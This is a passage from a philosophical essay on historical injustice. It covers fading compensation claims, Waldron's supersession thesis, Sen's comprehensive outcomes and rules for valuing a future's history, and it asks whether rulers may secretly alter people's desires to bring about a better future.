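The philosopher George Sher (2004) asks how far back claims to compensation can go. Even if people may deserve redress for a wrong done ten or twenty generations ago, it is unclear whether they do after five hundred or a thousand. In *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981), he argued that such claims fade because what the descendants would have had without the wrong depends increasingly on choices people would have made after it.

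Suppose a conqueror seizes a field worth 100. If the owner had kept it, she would have left it to her daughter, who would have doubled its value by draining it. The daughter's son would then have doubled the value again by planting an orchard. Instead, the family has no field and no compensation.

| Generation | What the family would have had | The field as the conqueror took it | Later work that nobody did |
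|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Daughter | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Grandson | 400 | 100 | 300 |

The grandson has 400 less than he would have had, but three-quarters of that would have come from work that he and his mother never did. People normally become entitled to the rewards of work by doing it. On this argument, they are not entitled to the full reward just because they would have done the work.

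Even the original 100 depends on later choices, because the grandmother and the daughter would each have had to pass it on. If each was equally likely to spend it instead, its expected value is 50 for the daughter and 25 for the grandson. After ten such inheritances, it would be about 0.1. Real families don't make these choices at random, but what they would have done becomes harder to estimate with each generation.

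An obvious objection is that the family could not drain a field the conqueror had taken, so it seems unfair to hold the missing work against them. If a careless driver breaks a pianist's hands, a court may make him pay for the concerts she could no longer give. But it would also allow for the chance that she would have retired or lost her audience. These uncertainties grow when the claim depends on the careers of several people, some of whom were not yet born.

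A different reply avoids most of the guesswork. If the conqueror refuses to return the field to the daughter, he wrongs her as well as her mother, and his heir wrongs the grandson by refusing in turn. The grandson can then complain about a wrong done in his own lifetime, which also helps with the non-identity problem. *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* considers Robert, a present-day descendant of slaves who probably would not have existed without slavery, but who did exist when someone refused to pay him what his family was due. The reply works only if claims pass down through families and someone alive still has a duty to meet them.

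### When circumstances overtake a wrong

In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can *supersede* an injustice, making an unjust situation just. In his best-known example, groups living on a plain each have a waterhole, and there is plenty of water for everyone. One group forces its way into another's waterhole while keeping its own for itself. This is unjust, and the intruders ought to leave. Later, every waterhole dries up except the one they invaded. They would now die if they left, so they are entitled to share the water, even though they first came there wrongfully.

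Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, retells the example with three groups of explorers stranded on a small planet. Each has its own supply of resources, but a natural disaster later destroys the B group's supply. Only the A group is near enough to help, and its supply can keep both groups alive, though neither will flourish. Harrison compares a history in which the Bs never touched the As' supply before the disaster with one in which they had been taking from it unjustly for generations. The Bs may use the As' supply after the disaster in both cases, so their unjust past does not outweigh their present claim to survive.

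Waldron applies the argument to his own country, New Zealand, where settlers wrongfully took Maori land. He does not deny the original injustice, but argues that later generations may have built their lives on such land and come to depend on it, so taking it from them could be a new injustice (Lambrecht 2025, *Supersession-Proof Reparations*). Lambrecht names critics who reply that the argument does not apply to every kind of wrong, and perhaps never to the taking of land. Harrison also notes that some Indigenous peoples' identity is tied to particular places. If so, a change that moves them elsewhere may destroy the group even if every member survives.

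A superseded right may have ended, or someone else's need may only have outweighed it. The difference matters if rain refills the intruders' old waterhole. The intruders may stay if the owners permanently lost their exclusive right in the drought, but should go home if need only outweighed that right. The distinction also affects compensation. Vallentyne observes that people with a sufficient justification for crossing someone's rights usually still have to apologise or compensate. Harrison thinks reparation requires wrongful conduct, and compares necessary taking to an accident in which a law-abiding driver hits a jaywalker. On this view, the Bs owe no reparation for using the supply to survive after the disaster, although they may owe it for what they took before.

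### What people may still owe

Harrison mainly criticises Waldron for treating two kinds of remedy as one. *Restitution* gives back the thing someone took, while *reparation* tries to make up for the harm. Lambrecht illustrates the difference with a stolen bicycle. A thief who keeps it for a month should return it and pay the owner's bus fares. If he has destroyed it, he can't return it, but he can still pay and apologise. Similarly, people who can no longer give land back may still owe something for having taken it.

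Harrison thinks that even if a third group made up the As' losses, the Bs would still owe the As reparation, because the Bs did the wrong. Harrison adds that people who wrong others in this way treat them as having less worth or dignity. Making amends may therefore require a sincere admission that this was false, as well as money.

This view makes the claim depend on an injury, and Lambrecht argues that it therefore faces the non-identity problem and the difficulty of tracing causes over generations. Lambrecht prefers to base claims on having been wronged, which does not require a loss. A man who sneaks into an empty house, sleeps in the owner's bed and leaves no trace has wronged the owner without making her worse off. This helps explain why prosperity alone does not settle a claim. However, a wrong to a person's ancestors is not automatically a wrong to her, so her own claim must be connected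 in some way to how people have treated her.

In *Freedom From Past Injustices*, Perez (2012) argues that individuals have a right to a clean slate and that almost all arguments for redress across generations are unconvincing. But he distinguishes between people who gained unjustly from past wrongs and people who did not. The distinction matters because a woman may reasonably object to paying for her great-grandfather's crime, but her objection is weaker if she lives in the house he stole.

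### Whether delay should pay

If claims fade, wrongdoers have a reason to wait. In the field example, a conqueror who repaid the owner at once would lose 100, but if his family held out until the grandson's time and then paid the expected value, they would lose only 25. Supersession has a similar problem, because settlers who resist long enough may acquire the attachments that make it wrong to remove them.

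Waldron answers that nobody should pretend supersession is impossible merely to discourage theft. This is a fair answer to the question of whether circumstances can change what justice requires. But a society also has to choose public rules, and it can reasonably reject a rule that gives people a reason to steal and wait for circumstances to change.

Charging interest would remove the reward for waiting. At 2 per cent a year, a debt of 100 grows to about 440 in 75 years, so the conqueror's family would lose by delaying repayment. But after a thousand years the debt would be about 40 billion, which could exceed everything the society owned. Full interest therefore cannot be right for very old wrongs, even if it is sensible for recent ones.

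Waldron has since partly conceded to his critics. He accepts that supersession comes in degrees, and that it may end the duty to return a thing without cancelling compensation already due for the original wrong and the years of unjust possession. This reduces the advantage of delay without requiring anyone to expel people from the only waterhole. Delay still has a practical advantage, since the victims may die before anyone pays them.

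### A thousand years after the conquest

Suppose the last period of future B continues for a thousand years, and everyone in it is free and equal. They vote, speak and move as freely as the people of A. None of the conquerors or their victims is still alive, and nobody is poorer because of which side their ancestors were on.

Nozick's rough rule for the worst off does not settle who should compensate whom here, because everyone is equally well off. Records of descent might not help either. Ten generations back, each person has 1,024 places in her family tree. If one per cent of the original population were conquerors and people married without regard to origin, only about one person in 30,000 would have no conqueror among those ancestors. Nearly everybody would both owe compensation and be owed it. The result would be very different if the two groups had married only among themselves, or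 if the conquered people had survived as a nation with its own claims.

B also has a possible just history, because people could have reached its condition the way they did in A. But A's history is not close to B's, because the conquest played a large part in founding B and B's first generation never gave the agreement found in A. If B's institutions only protect individual rights, Nozick would keep them anyway. If they limit those rights, for example by taxing everyone to pay for schools, his test depends on whether people now would consent to them and accept their ancestors' imagined consent.

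Because the record was erased, the people of B may support their institutions in the belief that their ancestors designed them together. Some might withdraw their support if they knew the truth, so what they say now is poor evidence of what they would accept. Erasure also prevents the admission of wrongdoing that Harrison counts as part of repair. It may make old claims look abandoned, but that should not count in the rulers' favor. In many legal systems, the time limit for bringing a claim does not run while the wrongdoer is hiding the facts, so that he does not benefit from the concealment as well as the crime.

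However, the people born later did not hide anything. If a fire had destroyed the same records by accident, they would know just as little and be no more to blame. The erasure differs from the fire mainly in what the rulers did, including the lie they left behind, and that does not weaken the claim of a farmer born nine hundred years later to her farm.

A thousand years could make B's institutions as legitimate as A's for the people who live under them, provided that those people are really free to change them and can find out the truth. It could not make the conquest itself legitimate, because nothing that happens later gives the first generation a choice it did not have. If the conquest is enough to condemn B's present institutions, A's past matters too, since the society of its first period probably had conquests of its own. If a thousand years of free and equal life cannot make up for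 an unjust founding, a few periods of good discussion may not be enough for A, unless people used them to deal with older wrongs.

If historians in B eventually uncover the conquest, they cannot compensate its victims, and they may be unable to say which living people owe anything to which others. They can still publish what they found and let people reconsider their institutions. If officials suppress the evidence to keep the peace, they will wrong people who are alive now.

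## Whether the past can change how good a future is

Suppose the people of future B uncover the conquest and settle every claim that anyone can still make because of it. They may then owe one another nothing, and their institutions may be as just as A's. Someone could still think B is worse than A because it began with a conquest, even after allowing for the welfare the conquest destroyed. This is a judgement about how good the future is, so an account of justice or legitimacy cannot settle it. Whether the judgement is correct depends on what belongs in the description of a future and how the value of the whole relates to the value of its parts.

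### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. His example is a garden party where one chair is clearly the most comfortable. A guest would be delighted if her host led her to it, but if she has to choose for herself, she takes a plainer chair to avoid grabbing the best one. An observer who records only who sits where will think her preferences are inconsistent, but they make sense once he also records how people came to sit there.

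Sen calls the result alone, such as who sits where, a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process that led to that result. Futures A and C have the same culmination outcome and the same welfare along the way, but their comprehensive outcomes differ because only one includes a secret alteration.

Sen applied the distinction to ethics in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (Sen, 2000). He defends judging choices by their consequences, as long as these include actions and processes. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, quotes a later example from Sen in which a presidential candidate says that what matters is to win the election and "to win it fairly". She is aiming at a comprehensive outcome, which includes how she wins, so a rigged victory would give her the office but not what she wanted.

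Some theorists object that an action cannot be one of its own consequences. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, replies that one result of successfully doing something is that it has happened. He sees nothing strange in saying that 1976 was a very bad year for civil rights in India because the government's policies led to many violations. Sen also discusses the warrior Arjuna, who hesitates before a great battle in the *Bhagavad Gita*. Arjuna objects that many people will die, that he loves and respects many of them, and that he would have to do much of the killing himself. A count of the dead covers only the first objection. Krishna answers that Arjuna must do his duty whatever the consequences, while Sen thinks that all three objections deserve weight.

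### What the wider description adds, and what it costs

If the description of an outcome includes how it came about, people can weigh the process against other good things. Qizilbash adapts a case from Sen, which assumes that women tend to live longer than men when there is no discrimination. In one state, without discrimination, a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. In the other, discrimination against the woman brings both figures to 74. The total is 148 years in each state, so someone who cares only about the total and its equal distribution will prefer the second. Someone who also counts the discrimination as a bad feature of the outcome may prefer the first. Sen thinks avoiding discrimination matters more here.

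But with this wider description of outcomes, "judge by outcomes" excludes much less. Qizilbash notes that Sen once contrasted judging by outcomes with the views of Nozick and Karl Marx, who cared about how the current state of affairs came about. If the outcome includes that history, Nozick's followers can judge by outcomes too. Ranking comprehensive outcomes is therefore a historical principle by Nozick's definition, even if we call it consequential evaluation. The wider description also doesn't settle how much the process counts. Two people could both include the alteration in their description of C, yet one could think it a minor flaw and the other think it ruined everything.

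The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied to Sen in *Sen and Consequentialism* (2001), which describes this as an area of relative disagreement between them because Sen is much more attracted to consequentialism. In Scanlon's theory, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this theory, C's rulers acted wrongly because people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed others to remake them in secret. One can then add that the wrong makes C a worse outcome, but we must first judge the rulers' conduct to know that there is something bad to add.

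Sen can accept that order of explanation and still reasonably ask why someone comparing futures should ignore a wrong that happened in one of them. But this leaves open whether every wrong makes the world worse. If a man breaks a promise to his dead brother and nobody suffers, he may have acted wrongly, but it is not obvious that a spectator has reason to regret it.

The garden chair example is weak evidence on this point. The guest avoids the chair because *she* would be grabbing it, and she might not care if a stranger took it. Likewise, part of Arjuna's trouble is that he would be the killer. Sen allows for this, since he is concerned with how the person who has to choose evaluates the options. But the spectator who hopes for A or C is not responsible for either. If process matters only to the people who carry it out, the spectator has no reason to mind what C's rulers did, even though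 they had a reason not to do it.

Sen also denies that every pair of outcomes must have a ranking. Suppose people reach a total welfare of 20 by discussion in one future and 26 by secret alteration in another. Someone who values both welfare and consent may have no way to weigh one against the other, and may judge that neither future is better. Sen argues that people can still choose rationally by taking an option that is not worse than any other available. This may be the most honest answer in some cases, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much welfare is worth giving up for legitimate change.

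### Five ways to value a future

Writing the options as formulas shows how they differ. Let *s*ₜ be people's condition in period *t*, and *v*(*s*ₜ) its welfare score. *T* is the last period, Σ is the sum over all periods, and *k* is the number of illegitimate steps in the future's history. The table counts the conquest in B and the alteration in C as one such step each. Its penalty of 20 and discount of 0.8 are arbitrary.

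| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last period | *v*(*s*_T) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | Σ*v*(*s*ₜ) | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| Sum with a fixed penalty | Σ*v*(*s*ₜ) − 20*k* | 26 | −2 | 6 |
| Sum with a discount | 0.8ᵏ × Σ*v*(*s*ₜ) | 26 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| Condition | Good only if *k* = 0 | May be good | Not good | Not good |

The last-period rule and the plain sum are end-state principles because they use only the scores. The other rules are historical because they also use *k*.

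Economists sometimes multiply different benefits instead of adding them, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining. Sen remarks that people are so used to adding that it may seem the only way to combine benefits. The choice between adding and multiplying matters here because a penalty takes away a fixed amount, while a discount takes away a fixed share.

Now let the society in each future stay at 10 for another 1,000 periods.

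| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 10,026 | 10,018 | 10,026 |
| Sum with a fixed penalty of 20 | 10,026 | 9,998 | 10,006 |
| Sum with a discount of 0.8 | 10,026 | 8,014 | 8,021 |
| Condition | May be good | Not good | Not good |

The penalty of 20 removes more than three-quarters of C's value in the short future and about 0.2 per cent in the long one. The discount removes a fifth of C's value in both cases, so the loss grows from 5.2 points to about 2,005. The condition has the same effect however long the future is.

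We cannot tell from people's reactions to short cases which rule they hold. If the penalty were 5.2 instead of 20, C would be worth 20.8 over four periods, the same as under the discount, but over the long future the two rules differ by 2,000 points.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose that in a future E, people change their society by discussion and score 4, 5, 7 and 9, then 9 in every later period. After *n* further periods, E's total is 25 + 9*n*. With the penalty, C's value is 6 + 10*n*, which exceeds E's once *n* is greater than 19. With the discount, C's value is 20.8 + 8*n*, which is always lower than E's. Someone who accepts the penalty must therefore eventually prefer secret alteration to legitimate change that leads to slightly lower welfare, while someone who accepts the discount must be willing to give up nearly a fifth of everyone's welfare, for as long as the society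 lasts, to avoid one illegitimate step at the start.

Long futures also give people more time to do wrong. If a society has a half per cent chance of taking an illegitimate step in each period, it will take about five such steps in a thousand periods, and has about one chance in 150 of taking none. Five steps would subtract 100 points under the penalty, about 1 per cent of A's long total. Under the discount, they would reduce that total to less than a third, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.328. The condition would rule out almost every long future, including some wonderful ones, and would treat them the same as futures of unbroken tyranny. Ranking the futures that fail the condition by their sums could fix this, but C would then tie with any equally prosperous future that had also failed.

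### Problems with the penalty and the discount

Both the penalty and the discount require a way to count steps. If C's rulers altering everyone counts as a single step, the penalty is 20. If it counts as one step for each of a million people, the penalty is 20 million and the discount leaves almost none of C's value. Counting people seems right for judging how much wrong the rulers did, but it makes the result depend heavily on population size, which the example keeps fixed only for convenience.

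The discount also goes wrong when a future's total is negative. If people's lives are so bad that a future totals −100, multiplying by 0.8 gives −80, so an illegitimate step would improve it. A supporter could discount only positive totals and make negative ones more negative. She would still need to say exactly which lives score zero, because moving the zero point changes the total and therefore the size of a one-fifth discount.

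It also seems odd that the same act by C's rulers should subtract 5.2 points if the society soon ends and 2,005 points if it flourishes for an age. A supporter can answer that many more people live with the results in the longer future. But this answer suggests a different rule, under which the loss continues only while people are still living with an uncorrected wrong.

Suppose the future loses 2 points for every such period, starting with the second, when the alteration begins. The long version of C then loses 2,006 points, almost the same as under the discount. But if people learn the truth after 50 further periods and gain the power to reconsider what they have become, the loss stops at 106, while the discount would still subtract about 2,005. Anyone who thinks that openness and repair can improve a future, and not only make up for past wrongs, has a reason to prefer a loss for each period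 to a discount on the total.

### Organic unities and desert

None of the historical rules is worth using if only welfare at each time matters. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general reason to doubt that the value of a whole must equal the total value of its parts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he calls a whole an *organic unity* if its value bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thinks that the object has little value if nobody sees it, and that awareness has little value by itself, but that the two together have a great deal.

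On Moore's view, the parts of a whole keep their own value, so someone who follows him can say that the last period of C is exactly as good as the last period of A, even though C as a whole is worse. The fixed penalty fits this view because it lowers the total without changing any period's score. The penalty for each period fits a different view, that living with an uncorrected wrong makes those periods themselves less good.

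Organic unities show only that history *could* matter. Moore's principle doesn't specify which wholes are worth more than their parts, and someone could use it just as easily to claim that a glorious conquest improves a future.

Desert, or what people deserve, is one way the past might affect how good a future is. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two imaginary universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the second, the reverse is true. Ross thinks very few people would hesitate to call the first better. If what people deserve depends on what they have done, the value of their present happiness also depends on the past.

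Desert, like the merit principles Nozick discusses, counts against B and C mainly while the wrongdoers are alive, so it gives much less reason to rate the thousandth period lower.

### Two lives with the same total

The best-known argument that order matters concerns a single life. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) describes one life that improves from deprivation and struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that declines from bliss to disaster and a miserable old age. Even if the two lives contain equal sums of momentary well-being, Velleman thinks most people would regard the one that improves as better.

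Velleman thinks people who prefer the rising life would say that a life that gets better is, other things equal, better than one that gets worse. A defender of sums can object that these people don't really accept that the totals are equal, perhaps because they assume that misery is worse in old age, but Velleman doubts this. He also points out that if lives were sums, a happy childhood would put a person ahead whatever came later, and readers of a biography don't think of its subject that way.

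The philosopher Michael Slote suggested that people give more weight to goods that come late in life. Velleman thinks timing alone explains little. A politician who knew only that he would have ten good years might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care if he learned that one decade was the reward for years of working his way up and the other came before his downfall. Velleman concludes that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and so change what the earlier events contribute to the value of the life.

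Velleman's other examples keep the slope fixed. Suppose the politician struggles for years and then becomes happy, either because he wins an election or because he wins a lottery and retires. His well-being could rise by the same amount either way, but only the election makes his struggle worthwhile. Similarly, a person who suffers a misfortune may learn something from it, or may learn something equally useful from an encyclopedia. In Velleman's terms, learning from the encyclopedia only *offsets* the misfortune, while learning from the misfortune *redeems* it by giving it a place in the person's progress.

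These examples resemble the comparison of A and C more closely than the two lives with opposite slopes do, because well-being rises equally fast in A and C. The people of A become prosperous through their own discussion, as the politician becomes happy by winning an election. The altered adults in C are more like the lottery winner, because their earlier hopes and arguments contributed nothing to what came afterwards.

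Philosophers disagree about what the examples show. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) asks why an upward slope appeals to us and what we can learn from it about well-being. According to Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Dorsey argues that shape can matter even if momentary well-being fully determines the value of a life. That might be true if a person's well-being now depends partly on other times, for instance on whether her present work will succeed. Brown thinks that holding both views requires stronger commitments than Dorsey recognises. The dispute affects how to account for any loss in C, since a sum can include it only if the alteration reduces well-being at particular moments.

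### What a snapshot leaves out

Adding up a future's value period by period assumes *separability of times*. In *The value of living longer*, Broome defines this as the assumption that people's well-being at one time can be valued independently of their well-being at other times, and that these separate values together determine the value of the whole. In *Population, separability, and discounting*, he adds that the question of whether times are separable comes before the question of whether later benefits count for less, because nobody can discount the value of a time unless that time has a value of its own.

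If times are separable, connections between periods cannot change how good a future is. Broome thinks times are not separable, because of the value of a long life. Suppose two countries each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all equally well off, with a new person immediately replacing anyone who dies. Everyone lives to 80 in the first country and to 40 in the second, so over 160 years the first has four lives and the second has eight. The two countries look the same at any particular moment, so someone who values each moment separately must call them equally good. Broome thinks the country with longer lives is better.

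Broome admits that a determined opponent could deny that long lives are better in this way, a view he calls *separatism*. A separatist values the well-being that an extra year contains but doesn't care whether it goes to someone already alive or to a replacement. Broome grants that arguments like Parfit's, which make personal identity less important, might support separatism, but he finds the view implausible.

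One could also try to defend snapshots by *dispersing* a value, which means assigning parts of it to particular times. For example, a person with a long life expectancy might count as healthier on every day of her life. Broome insists that dispersal needs a justification. If biodiversity is valuable, one could divide its value into shares and call each share part of somebody's well-being, but this would be arbitrary without evidence that biodiversity makes that person's life better. Likewise, anyone who presents the deduction of 2 points for each period in C as a loss of well-being has to explain why people who are content and never learn of the alteration are worse off in each of those periods.

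Broome rejects separability of times but accepts *separability of lives*, the view that each person's life can be valued independently of other people's well-being, and that the values of all the lives determine the value of the whole. He derives it from the *principle of personal good*, that how good a distribution is depends only on how well off individual people are. He defends it further in *Separability of Lives*, a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*. Broome argues that if inequality is bad, it is bad because it is unfair to particular individuals, so he does not consider it a counterexample, even though it is a relation between people.

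So Broome's argument against separate times does not show that a civilisation's history matters in itself. If he is right about lives, C can be worse than A only if someone's life is worse in C. This is plausibly true of the adults whom the rulers altered. A woman who spent 40 years working towards one kind of life, and then found herself wanting another for no reason of her own, may have had a worse life than a woman in A who changed her mind, even if they were equally well off every day. But only people who were alive at the time bear this loss. It does not grow if the society lasts another thousand periods, so it supports something like the fixed penalty.

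To show that the loss keeps growing, one must show that people born later also have worse lives. Those people have false beliefs about how their society began, and it may be bad for a person to be deceived about something so important. If so, each deceived generation adds to the loss until someone tells the truth. It is much harder to see why the alteration would make later people's lives worse once they knew about it and were free to respond.

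### Egyptology and the decision to have children

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against letting the past affect present choices. He considers the view that we should raise the average quality of all lives ever lived. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would score 5. If nine people had lived before, with an average of 6, the child would lower the average to 5.9. If their average had been 4, she would raise it to 4.1. On this view, whether the couple should have her would depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Parfit thinks research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

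The objection is convincing against averages, and it also counts against one of the historical rules. Suppose an illegitimate reform would raise the total welfare of all future periods from 1,000 to 1,400. Under each rule, whether the reform makes the future better may depend on the total welfare of everyone who has already lived.

| Past welfare | Without the reform | With a discount on the whole | With a discount only after the reform | With a fixed penalty |
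|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 1,520 | 1,620 | 1,880 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,720 | 3,120 | 3,380 |

If an illegitimate step discounts the value of all of history, the reform improves the future if past people had little welfare and makes it worse if they had a lot. This is Parfit's problem again, since an illegitimate step taken today would reduce the value of happiness in ancient Egypt. If the step instead carries a fixed penalty, or discounts only the value of what follows it, whether the reform improves the future does not depend on past welfare. With these particular numbers, the reform's benefits are large enough to improve the future under either of these rules.

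The condition that every step toward a future be legitimate has a similar problem. Once someone has taken an illegitimate step, no future can count as good, so the condition gives people no reason to avoid another. They would have to check all of history to find out whether their own conduct could affect whether the future counts as good.

Parfit's objection does not prove that the past is never relevant. Egyptology is directly relevant to whether a museum ought to return a statue, because the answer depends on who took it and how. His example is persuasive because the welfare of ancient Egyptians has no connection with the couple or their child. A conquest that founded the couple's society, or a deception that still shapes what they believe about themselves, is less obviously irrelevant.

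### Present traces

Another way to limit the influence of the past is to say that history matters only through its *present traces*, such as ruined land, old grudges, poverty, memories and records. History then keeps most of its practical importance, since a society founded by conquest will often distrust its officials, and one that has discussed its problems will often be better at discussing the next one. The view implies only that if two societies were alike in every present respect, their pasts could not make one better than the other.

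*Well-Being and Time*, a chapter that shares Velleman's title, takes a similar position about single lives. It argues that we should add the good in a life and subtract the bad, that no period inherently counts for less than any other, and that narrative facts matter only when they affect a person's experience. On this view, the lottery winner's life is as good as the election winner's if it feels the same to live. The view presumably also implies that the altered adults in C lost nothing.

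However, people often value things for a history that leaves no trace in them. A widow may treasure the ring her husband gave her. If a thief secretly replaces it with a perfect copy, her experience doesn't change, but most people would say she has lost something. Someone who thinks the past matters only through its present traces can reply that the ring matters to her only because she *thinks* it is the one he gave her. But if she could choose beforehand between the real ring and a copy she would believe was real, she would care which one she got.

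The view also has an awkward result for B. If the conquest matters now only through its traces, the rulers made it matter less by erasing the record, and erasing more would have made it matter even less. That may not be absurd, since people may be happier if they never hear about an old atrocity. But a person who would rather know the truth about her country, even if it made her less happy, cares about more than how things seem now.

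Parfit's neutrality about time is compatible with much of this. The London Review of Books article *One Life to Lead*, which reviews a book by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, explains that Parfit thought it irrational to care less about pain once it is over. The misery of B's second period should therefore count fully in the total, however long ago it happened. Parfit's remark about Egyptology concerns a different question, whether past welfare should change how we judge adding a life now. One can accept that past suffering counts as much as present suffering and still deny that it makes present happiness worth less.

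### From one life to a whole civilisation

Velleman's examples are about people who remember their struggles and live to see the result, but no one lives through the whole of a civilisation. Reversing the scores of future A gives a history in which welfare falls from 10 to 7, then 5, then 4. If each period contains a different generation and each person's welfare is constant throughout life, the two histories contain equally good lives in a different order. By Broome's principle of personal good, neither history is better.

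Because real generations overlap, many people in an improving society will see their own lives improve, and many in a declining one will see theirs get worse. If Velleman is right about lives, the rising history contains better lives than the declining one, even though both have the same total. This gives a reason to prefer progress to decline without treating the civilisation as a person with a story of its own.

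Parfit's view of personal identity strengthens the comparison between a civilisation and a single life in one respect. Broome explains in *Utilitarian metaphysics?* that, on this view, the boundaries within a life are like the boundaries between lives. A woman at 20 and the same woman at 70 are somewhat like two people. One might conclude from this either that a civilisation's shape matters because a life's shape does, or that neither matters because both are only collections of separate stages.

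Most people think the difference between one life and many matters. *Separateness of Persons* gives the example of going to the dentist, which can be sensible because the person who suffers the discomfort also gets the benefit. The farmer whom B's conquerors robbed never saw the prosperity of the last period. A lesson can redeem a misfortune in one's own life, but saying that later success redeemed the farmer's suffering would treat a benefit that went entirely to others as if it were his.

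Narrative value can even favour the wrong futures. Suppose two societies suffer the same conquest, and the survivors of one build a great civilisation on its results, while the survivors of the other become equally prosperous through an unrelated discovery. If redemption matters for civilisations, the first history is better because the conquest led to something good. A conqueror could use this argument to defend the conquest. People who want history to count in favour of consent therefore need a view, beyond the idea of a good story, about which connections between past and present are valuable.

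Some connections between generations seem valuable for the people involved. Builders may begin a cathedral that their grandchildren will finish, and campaigners may work for a law that passes only after they die. Velleman holds that later events cannot change how well a person was doing on a past day, but can change the value of her life as a whole. If this remains true after her death, the first generation of A may have better lives because later people chose to carry on what it started when they could have refused. In C, people may appear to carry on the same work, but the rulers have made sure that they want to, so a founder who hoped that her descendants would freely agree with her did not get what she hoped for.

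## Whether a better future may be imposed

Someone who rejects every argument that history affects the value of a future can still condemn the rulers of future C. She can consistently hold that C is as good as A but that nobody was entitled to bring it about. Suppose a surgeon secretly removes a sleeping neighbour's appendix, which would otherwise have burst the next day. The neighbour is better off, but the surgeon had no right to operate.

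People who count illegitimate steps against a future's value in some cases have to be less strict about what rulers may do than people who don't, though one might expect them to be at least as strict.

### One imposition to prevent five

Suppose a government learns that a popular movement will soon take power and secretly alter everyone's desires once in each of the next five generations. The government can prevent this with one secret alteration that makes people slightly more suspicious of charming leaders, so that the movement never wins an election. Warnings and arrests would not work. Total welfare will be 1,000 either way, and each alteration counts as one illegitimate step. The rules for valuing a future give these results.

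| Rule | The government alters people once | The government refuses, and five alterations follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum with a fixed penalty of 20 | 980 | 900 |
| Sum with a discount of 0.8 | 800 | 328 |
| Condition | Not good | Not good |

Under the penalty or the discount, the future with the government's alteration is better. Anyone who accepts one of these rules, and thinks people should always bring about the better future, must recommend the alteration. If she disapproves of secret alteration more strongly and raises the penalty, she has more reason to carry it out. At 20 points per step, the alteration improves the future by 80 points, and at 200 points per step, by 800.

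In the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers someone who wants the state to protect only people who pay for protection. This person seems inconsistent, since he cares about rights above all yet leaves some people's rights unprotected. Nozick replies that this person is inconsistent only if anyone who cares about rights must aim for the fewest violations overall. Nozick calls this aim a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces happiness with the avoidance of violations, weighted by seriousness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is burning and killing its way through part of a town. A utilitarian of rights must favour punishing a man known to be innocent if that would calm the mob and so reduce the weighted total of violations.

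A *side constraint* limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations of that constraint. If there is a side constraint against altering people without their consent, the government must refuse to do so, even though five such alterations will follow.

The constraint still permits some force. Nozick allows it against a person who poses a threat, and perhaps even against an innocent threat, such as a man whom somebody has thrown down a well on top of you. The government could therefore have arrested the plotters if arrests would have worked. A minister might argue that the voters are innocent threats, because their votes will bring the movement to power. Nozick says that innocent threats need different principles, which he does not work out. But the minister's argument would let any government alter its opponents whenever it expected them to vote badly.

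Schmidt and Barrett ask whether a duty to prevent injustice would require people to hasten human extinction, since there can be no injustice without people. They expect many readers to think that this implication refutes the duty. A supporter of minimising violations can avoid the implication by weighing violations against other things. Nozick notes that people would rather live in an attractive society where others sometimes violate their rights than alone on a desert island. This reply removes the case for extinction but doesn't help with the government's choice, because welfare is the same whatever the government does.

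### Whether constraints are irrational

Nozick himself raises the obvious objection that, if it matters so much that nobody violates rights, this should be the goal. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls a rule an *agent-centred restriction* if it sometimes forbids a violation that would reduce the total number of violations of the same rule and have no other morally relevant consequences. He asks how it can be morally unacceptable to minimise morally objectionable conduct.

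Non-utilitarians can find this puzzling too. Scheffler traces the puzzle to what he calls *maximizing rationality*. If a person accepts that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. People reason this way about money, health and travel, so a defender of constraints has to explain why they should not do so when the goal is fewer violations.

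Nozick argues that people are separate, so a society is not a larger person who can accept pain now for its own benefit later. If the government alters people now to protect later generations, it uses one group to benefit others. The people it alters get nothing that makes up for their loss, and each has only one life.

But the people of the later generations also have only one life each, so their separateness seems an equally good reason to protect them. Nozick's point shows that their benefit does not compensate the people altered now, but it takes a further argument to show that the government may not impose an uncompensated loss to prevent five similar ones. Scheffler says he sees no important fact about persons that a theory could respect only by including such restrictions, though he grants that this is hardly conclusive.

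The argument from separateness also fits C poorly. C's rulers did not make some people worse off to benefit others, since everyone's welfare rose just as it did in A. Nozick acknowledges that the argument forbids sacrificing one person for another, and that a ban on using force for the victim's own good needs further steps, which must focus on the fact that each individual has a life *to lead*. On this view, the rulers wronged the first generation by taking over decisions that belonged to that generation, however well the decisions turned out.

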